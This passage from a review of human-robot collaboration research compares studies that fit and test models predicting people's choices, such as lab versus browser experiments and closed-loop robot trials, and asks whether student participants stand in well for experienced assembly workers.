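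Showing that two settings agree requires an equivalence test, in which researchers decide how large a difference would matter and then test whether the true difference is smaller. Hümmer and colleagues did not run one because they knew of no sound way to set that limit. If the limit were 20 percentage points and about half of people used a given strategy, a study would need roughly 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence.

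Instead, they looked for differences in how safe people felt, how hard the work seemed, and how much the robot blocked their view. They found no significant differences, and argue that behaviour would be unlikely to differ without a measurable difference in such factors. This is weak support, because a study of 29 people can easily miss a moderate difference. There was a nearly significant difference (p = 0.07) in how far participants agreed that the robot's way of moving made them uncomfortable. The questions also leave out other possible causes of a difference in behaviour. A mouse makes a distant block almost as easy to fetch as a near one, so a model fitted to browser choices might underestimate how much an operator at a real bench minds reaching for part A.

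*Evaluating User Behavior Consistency* (Hümmer, Riedelbauch and Henrich, 2025) reports a larger study with 48 people that also included crowdsourcing, and again concludes that decisions were consistent. The three settings still averaged only 16 people each. A more direct test would fit a decision model to browser choices and calculate its log loss on laboratory choices. If a model fitted to other laboratory choices did no better, the browser data would be good enough for predicting laboratory choices, even if the strategies did not match exactly.

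### From predicted choices to better teamwork

Four kinds of test provide evidence about a decision model, listed here roughly in order of how much they reveal about shared work:

1. The model fits choices that people have already made.
2. It predicts new choices.
3. People can predict a robot that uses the model.
4. The team works better when the robot acts on the model and a person responds. This is a closed-loop test.

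A robot can pass a later test without passing the earlier ones. The Aachen robot passed the third, at least with bricks, without predicting what its partner would do. Some agents in *Overcooked* passed the fourth without learning from human choices. In the card game Hanabi, the clone that best predicted human moves was the worst partner. To show that prediction helps, an engineer therefore has to vary the prediction while keeping the rest of the robot the same.

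Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested a decision model against the choices of 196 people online. Each participant controlled an on-screen character and worked with a virtual robot to complete five or six small tasks as quickly as possible. Either partner could do some of the tasks alone, but the others needed both at once.

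Each participant worked with three robots. The fixed robot kept to its initial plan unless that became impossible, and the reactive robot revised its plan whenever the person reached a goal. The predictive robot revised its plan while the person was still on the way. For half of the participants, the program gave the predictive robot the person's goal. For the other half, the robot used a noisy-rational model to infer the goal from the person's path, and its best guess was wrong about 27% of the time.

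| Robot | Time compared with the reactive robot | How often it competed with the person for a task |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.52 s slower | 18.1% |
| Reactive | – | 14.6% |
| Predictive, inferred the goal | 0.47 s faster | 8.6% |
| Predictive, knew the goal | 0.69 s faster | 1.5% |

Even with its errors, the robot that inferred participants' goals saved about two-thirds as much time as the robot that knew them. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the inferring robot 0.91 points higher than the reactive one, and the robot that knew their goals 1.44 points higher. Liu and colleagues were surprised that the errors did so little harm. A physical arm that has to stop and restart after a clash would lose more time with each mistake.

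The size of the effect depends partly on the experiment's design. The researchers picked layouts in which they expected the two robots to perform differently, some favouring the predictive robot and others the reactive one. They also made the person's character follow a curved path that initially misled the robot, because a straight path would have made the goal too obvious. The experiment is good evidence that better predictions can help a team, but it doesn't measure how much time they would save at a workbench.

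Höllerich's closed-loop test used a real robot arm and found no such benefit. Each of the 24 participants worked for about ten minutes with each of three versions of the robot. The first followed a fixed pattern. The second predicted the participant's preferences and took the block they were least likely to want. The third predicted preferences in the same way but took the block they were most likely to want.

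Participants did not rate the second robot, which used the predictions to keep out of their way, as significantly more fluent to work with than the fixed one. They rated the third 0.6 points lower than the fixed one on a five-point scale, and 21 of the 24 ranked it last. The predictions therefore contained enough information for a robot to annoy people by using them.

Höllerich suggests that the network learned poorly during the session, that the robot's early changes of behaviour looked random, and that the block a person wants least is not always the most useful one for the robot to place. The fixed robot was also a strong baseline because it placed mostly large blocks on the right side of the structure, so participants could learn this pattern and work elsewhere. Predicting a person's choices may add little when that person can already easily anticipate what the robot will do.

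Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, tested forecasts of where people would walk, which is a different problem from predicting which part they will choose. Pairs of people assembled block towers at small tables around a 3.5-metre square while a robot drove between the tables. The study took place in Michigan and Toulouse, and the final data came from 80 people. Each pair worked with five versions of the robot:

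- It ignored people completely.
- It assumed they would stand still.
- It assumed they would keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction.
- It used a neural network to forecast their paths.
- It assumed they would cooperate to avoid collisions.

The researchers measured the average distance between a person's predicted and actual positions over 4.8 seconds. Assuming constant speed and direction gave a smaller error than every other method tested, including the neural network, at both sites (1.15 m in Michigan and 0.93 m in Toulouse).

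People and teams reached fewer goals per second when the errors were smaller. Teams also got less done with the neural network or the cooperative planner than with the robot that ignored people, although people felt less discomfort with the neural network.

These correlations do not show that accurate forecasts slow people down, because someone who walks faster usually ends up farther from their forecast position and also finishes sooner. The analysis allowed for differences between participants, but a participant who sped up between trials could still produce this pattern. The robot also gave no help with the towers, so the team score averaged the person's progress with the robot's own rounds.

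Stratton and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit partly to the error measure, because two forecasts with the same average error can lead the robot to act differently. If a forecast underestimates someone's speed, for example, the robot may try to cross in front of them and end up blocking their way. Participants also did less to avoid the robot than it did to avoid them, contrary to the assumption behind the cooperative planner.

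An average score doesn't show how serious a decision model's mistakes are. Mistaking one identical screw for another is harmless, while failing to predict that the operator is about to lift a heavy casting could be dangerous. Log loss treats the two mistakes alike if the model gave the operator's actual choice the same probability in each case. An engineer should therefore also calculate the consequences of each error in the real job. The closed-loop test should include a robot that follows a simple, consistent rule. A robot with perfect knowledge, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, shows how much there is to gain from better predictions. Where perfect knowledge is unavailable, a hidden human controller like the one in Sobhani's experiments can provide a rougher standard.

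The table shows the strongest test that some of the main studies passed.

| Study | Participants | Task | Strongest test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hümmer and colleagues, 2024 | 29 | Placing blocks with a real or simulated arm | Described past choices |
| Brooks and Szafir | 102 online | Passing a virtual robot | Inferred known expectations from past moves |
| De Souza and colleagues | 20 graduate students | Answering drones' requests | New choices by the same people |
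| Binz et al. (Centaur) | Over 60,000 | Psychology experiments | New choices by new people, some in new tasks |
| Höllerich | 24, recruited on campus | Building with toy blocks and an arm | New choices by new people |
| Susanto and colleagues | 50, then 60 | Predicting a simulated robot's next part | People predicted the robot, at least with bricks |
| Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023 | 18 students | Building a model aeroplane | Closed loop: less waiting, but no faster overall |
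| Kwon and colleagues | 10 | Stacking cups with an arm | Closed loop: faster |
| Sobhani | 40 | Picking coloured blocks with an arm | Closed loop: fewer conflicts and faster |
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 online | *Overcooked* | Closed loop: higher scores in three of five kitchens |
| Liu and colleagues, 2016 | 196 online | Sharing tasks with a virtual robot | Closed loop: faster |
| Stratton and colleagues | 80 | Building towers around a moving robot | No gain from more accurate forecasts |

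### Students and workers

Most of these participants were students or people recruited on campus or online, and few were experienced assembly workers. In Susanto and colleagues' two experiments, participants rated their own assembly experience at an average of 2.3 and 2.5 on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

The pattern is common in related fields. *Exploring psychophysiological methods for human-robot collaboration in construction* (2025) reviewed experiments with 606 participants, only 127 of whom (about 21%) reported more than a year of construction experience. Even *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) recruited its 27 participants from staff and PhD students at Monash University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They supervised a simulated robot in a tunnel and took a quiz that assessed their expertise.

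*Deployment and Evaluation of a Flexible Human-Robot Collaboration Model* (2020) reports a study with ten production-line workers and supervisors from the manufacturer Schaeffler, five of whom had worked with industrial robots before. Its hypotheses were about whether the system felt flexible and reduced mental stress, so the study did not test a decision model.

Experience could make operators easier or harder to predict. Someone who has fitted the same part thousands of times may have a settled routine, while a student is still trying different assembly sequences. But an experienced worker may respond to things that a student would miss, such as a slightly loose joint or a tool that will be needed ten steps later. A student who works for an hour also has less reason to avoid straining their shoulder than someone on an eight-hour shift, so a model fitted to students might give too little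 weight to how far the operator has to reach.

To find out whether a model fitted to students' choices works for experienced operators, an engineer could test it on workers' choices. Testing it on held-out students cannot reveal differences between the two groups, because those students have the same limited experience as the rest. If the model's log loss is much higher for the workers than for students, and a model fitted to other workers predicts their choices well, the student data are the problem. If both models do badly, the engineer should look for a missing feature or ask the workers why they chose as they did.
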